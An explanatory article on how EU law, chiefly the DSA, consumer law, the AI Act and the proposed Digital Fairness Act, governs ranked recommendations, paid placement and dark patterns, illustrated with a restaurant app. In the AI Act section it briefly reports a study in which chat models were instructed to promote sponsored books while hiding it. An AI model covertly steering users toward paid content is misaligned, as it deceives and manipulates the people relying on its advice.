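ChatGPT was designated a very large search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026, with 159.1 million monthly users. The stricter duties begin four months after a company is notified, so they should apply to ChatGPT from around the end of the year. It is less clear how they will apply to an assistant that recommends three restaurants in a paragraph, because the DSA's definition of a recommender system refers to online platforms and their interfaces.

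### Design, parameters and a list without profiling

Article 25 forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't apply to practices already covered by the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or its data protection law. The directive covers much of what a booking site does to sell rooms. Manipulative interface designs, known as dark patterns, may still be illegal under the directive. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* quotes official guidance that authorities can use it against them.

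Article 27 requires platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, in plain language. These include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several rankings, the control for choosing between them must be easy to reach from the part of the page where the ranked list appears.

Article 38 applies only to very large services, which must offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's preferences or behaviour.

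A list without profiling isn't necessarily better. If the restaurant app sorted by average rating, it would meet the requirement and put B last. It could also sort by commission, because what a restaurant pays isn't personal data about the traveller. Article 38 protects people from guesses based on their past behaviour, but not from popularity bias or a platform's interest in its own earnings. An option to sort by journey time from an address the traveller types in would put B first, but the DSA lets the platform choose which option to offer.

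### Commissions and paid placement

Consumer law addresses commissions more directly. Since May 2022, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned search results that don't clearly disclose advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher position. According to the preamble to the amending directive, such payments can be indirect, such as a higher commission on each booking.

In the earlier example, restaurant A pays the app a 20% commission and B pays 10%. If A agreed to the higher rate in return for a better position, the app has to say so. The case is harder if A pays 20% for another reason and the app's formula happens to favour restaurants that earn it more money, but the commission may still be one of the main ranking parameters. A site where consumers can search offers from different sellers has to disclose those parameters in a section that opens directly from the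 results page, which is more useful to a traveller than a passage in the terms and conditions.

An EU case against Booking.com may clarify what platforms have to label. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against the company under the DSA on 21 October 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission to investigate how Booking.com combats scams and fraud*. Most of the case concerns fake listings and phishing, but one part concerns accommodation providers that appear higher in the results because they pay higher commissions, as described in Xinhua's *EU opens probe into Booking.com over scams, advertising transparency* (2026). Investigators will check whether Booking.com clearly labels these listings as advertisements and whether users can easily see who paid for them.

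The Commission hasn't yet decided whether Booking.com broke the law. If it finds a breach, travellers might see an "Ad" label and the name of the payer beside a boosted hotel.

Two other EU laws regulate rankings, mainly to protect businesses. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the ranking rules in the Platform-to-Business Regulation overlap with Article 27 but exist only to protect business users, such as a restaurant that wants to know why it ranks last. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest "gatekeeper" companies from ranking their own services above similar ones from rivals. Franck and Peitz (2026) find in *Recommendation Power* that the Act constrains the design of recommenders but doesn't regulate the power to recommend as such.

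### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, but the ban is narrow. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. This must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

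A disappointing dinner is unlikely to count as significant harm. Salvi and colleagues told chat models to promote sponsored books and hide that they were doing so. Those models could meet the other conditions, but a reader who ends up with a slightly worse book loses very little. Consumer law is the more likely remedy in such cases because it doesn't require significant harm.

The table shows what each rule would mean for someone looking at a list of restaurants or hotels.

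| Rule | What the traveller would see |
|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | No new message, but fewer tricks, such as a "no thanks" button hidden in pale text |
| DSA, Article 27 | A passage on ranking in the terms and conditions, and a control near the list if the platform offers a choice |
| DSA, Article 38 (very large services) | A way to get a list that ignores their past behaviour |
| Consumer law on ranking | A link from the results to the main ranking criteria |
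| Consumer law on paid placement | A label on any result that paid for a higher position |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Usually nothing, because the harm is too small |

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The Commission has fined three companies under the DSA: X (€120 million in December 2025), Temu (€200 million in May 2026) and AliExpress (€550 million in July 2026). The X decision was partly about deceptive design, because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as proof of identity. AliExpress had made binding commitments in June 2025, including one to make its recommender systems more transparent. In January 2026, the Commission began an investigation that covers X's recommender systems.

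No travel service has been fined. The Commission's list shows a single request for information about Google Maps, from January 2024, and nothing since.

Amazon asked the EU's General Court to cancel its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, its duty to offer recommendations without profiling. The court dismissed the case in November 2025, according to the judgment on the EU courts' website (CURIA, 2025).

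In October 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom won a case against Meta at the Amsterdam District Court. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but users had trouble finding them, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when people reopened them. The court ordered Meta to make the choice simple and to preserve it. A hotel site that returned to "our top picks" on every visit would raise the same problem.

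The DSA doesn't require platforms to publish how many people switch to the option without profiling, so it is hard to tell whether Article 38 has changed much. Even a low number could mean that people prefer personalised lists, dislike the alternative or never found the button.

Very large services must pay for an independent audit every year. Fabbri and Boratto used such audits in their study of controls on social media. DSA Observatory's *Platforms still use manipulative design despite DSA rules* describes an investigation whose findings could support enforcement under Article 25.

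### Fabbri's case for explanations people can act on

Fabbri, in *From Digital Nudging to Users’ Self-Determination*, argues that the DSA's stated aim goes further than its rules. According to the preamble, platforms should consistently make sure users know how recommenders affect what they see and can influence it, and should present the parameters in an "easily comprehensible" way. Fabbri infers from this something like a right to an explanation, because people can't understand how a list prioritises information unless the system behind it is explainable.

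Article 27 requires platforms to describe any options users have for changing the ranking, but doesn't require them to offer any. Fabbri adds that platforms arguably have no interest in offering such options voluntarily. Users' formal right to influence recommendations may therefore seldom apply in practice, at least on platforms too small for Article 38 to cover.

Fabbri proposes that platforms should also let users influence the type and outcome of recommendations directly on the page, and give non-experts personalised explanations of how the recommender influences them and how they can influence it. On the restaurant list, a note could read "A is first partly because it pays us more", next to a button that removes commissions from the ranking.

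The proposal responds to the objection that listing parameters in the terms of service, as Article 27 requires, informs no one. Few diners will open a legal document before choosing a restaurant. Those who do might read that the order depends on "relevance, ratings and commercial factors", which is true but doesn't tell them that B would otherwise come first. The description still has some value for regulators and journalists, who can compare it with how the ranking behaves and use it as evidence against the company if it is false.

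The platform would write the personalised explanations itself, and the film and book experiments show that a true explanation can persuade people without informing them. A platform might also need personal data to personalise an explanation, which conflicts with the choice of a user who has just turned profiling off. The button seems the stronger half of Fabbri's proposal, because the user can see the list change and an auditor can test whether it changed correctly.

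### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and apply directly in every member state. It is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

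Article 10 of the proposal repeats much of the DSA's ban on manipulative design but extends it to every trader with an online interface. It would therefore cover small restaurant apps and close the gap left by the exception in Article 25. The proposal would also ban ten specific dark patterns. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of false claims that a product is almost sold out. A restaurant app could still show "only 2 tables left" if that were true.

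In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the proposal's clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then apply to a design that keeps people scrolling even if they never buy anything. The proposal also covers what it calls addictive design. According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, that term had not appeared in the operative provisions of EU legislation before this autumn's proposals.

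For features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, the main remedy is an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves from designs that companies have deliberately tested on them, and compares the likely result to cookie banners. The Commission considered switching these features off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in, but this figure doesn't show what the public wants because it excludes everyone who opposed action.

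*The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021) recounts that Christel Schaldemose, who led the European Parliament's work on the DSA, wanted personalised recommendations off by default. That proposal failed, and the option without profiling replaced it.

The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable to include people in a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgment. Sibony and colleagues see this as recognizing that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances, not only age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that the threshold is too high, since exhaustion or loneliness can also change how people respond to commercial pressure. For example, a tired visitor looking for dinner in an unfamiliar city would probably not qualify.

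### A comparison from the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires platforms to list their ranking parameters. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings individual cases under its power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. In 2020, it settled with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that the site presented its rankings as objective while selling higher positions to companies. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000.

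EU consumer law requires a site to disclose payments for ranking even if it never claims to be impartial. In the US, the FTC would have an easy case against a restaurant app that sold first place in a list it called "impartial". If the app headed the same list "restaurants near you", the FTC would have to show that the page as a whole misled people about the payments.

### Whether the law distinguishes protective nudges

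None of these laws has a separate category for nudges that protect users. CERRE's *Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024), a report from a Brussels think tank, treats choice architecture as neutral in itself and says many design choices are helpful. The DSA's preamble sounds stricter because it says platforms should not be "deceiving or nudging" their users, but its examples include designs that benefit the platform and may go against the user's interests.

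The test in Article 25 is whether a design deceives, manipulates or impairs free and informed choice, and the article does not list good intentions as a defence. Printing A's journey time in large type should pass easily. The invented count of readers' favourites in the Brazilian book experiment would be hard to defend, even if it led people to better books. Moving B to the top without telling the traveller is less certain to pass, but if A remains visible with its rating, it would be difficult to argue that the traveller can no longer make an informed choice.

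The AI Act's ban requires significant harm, so it does not cover a hidden nudge that leaves people better off. The disclosure duties, by contrast, apply whatever the platform's motive. A platform covered by Article 27 of the Digital Services Act that ranks B higher because the journey is short must list journey time among its main parameters if journey time counts heavily in the ranking. The same applies to crowding if the app sends visitors to a quieter museum for the city's benefit.
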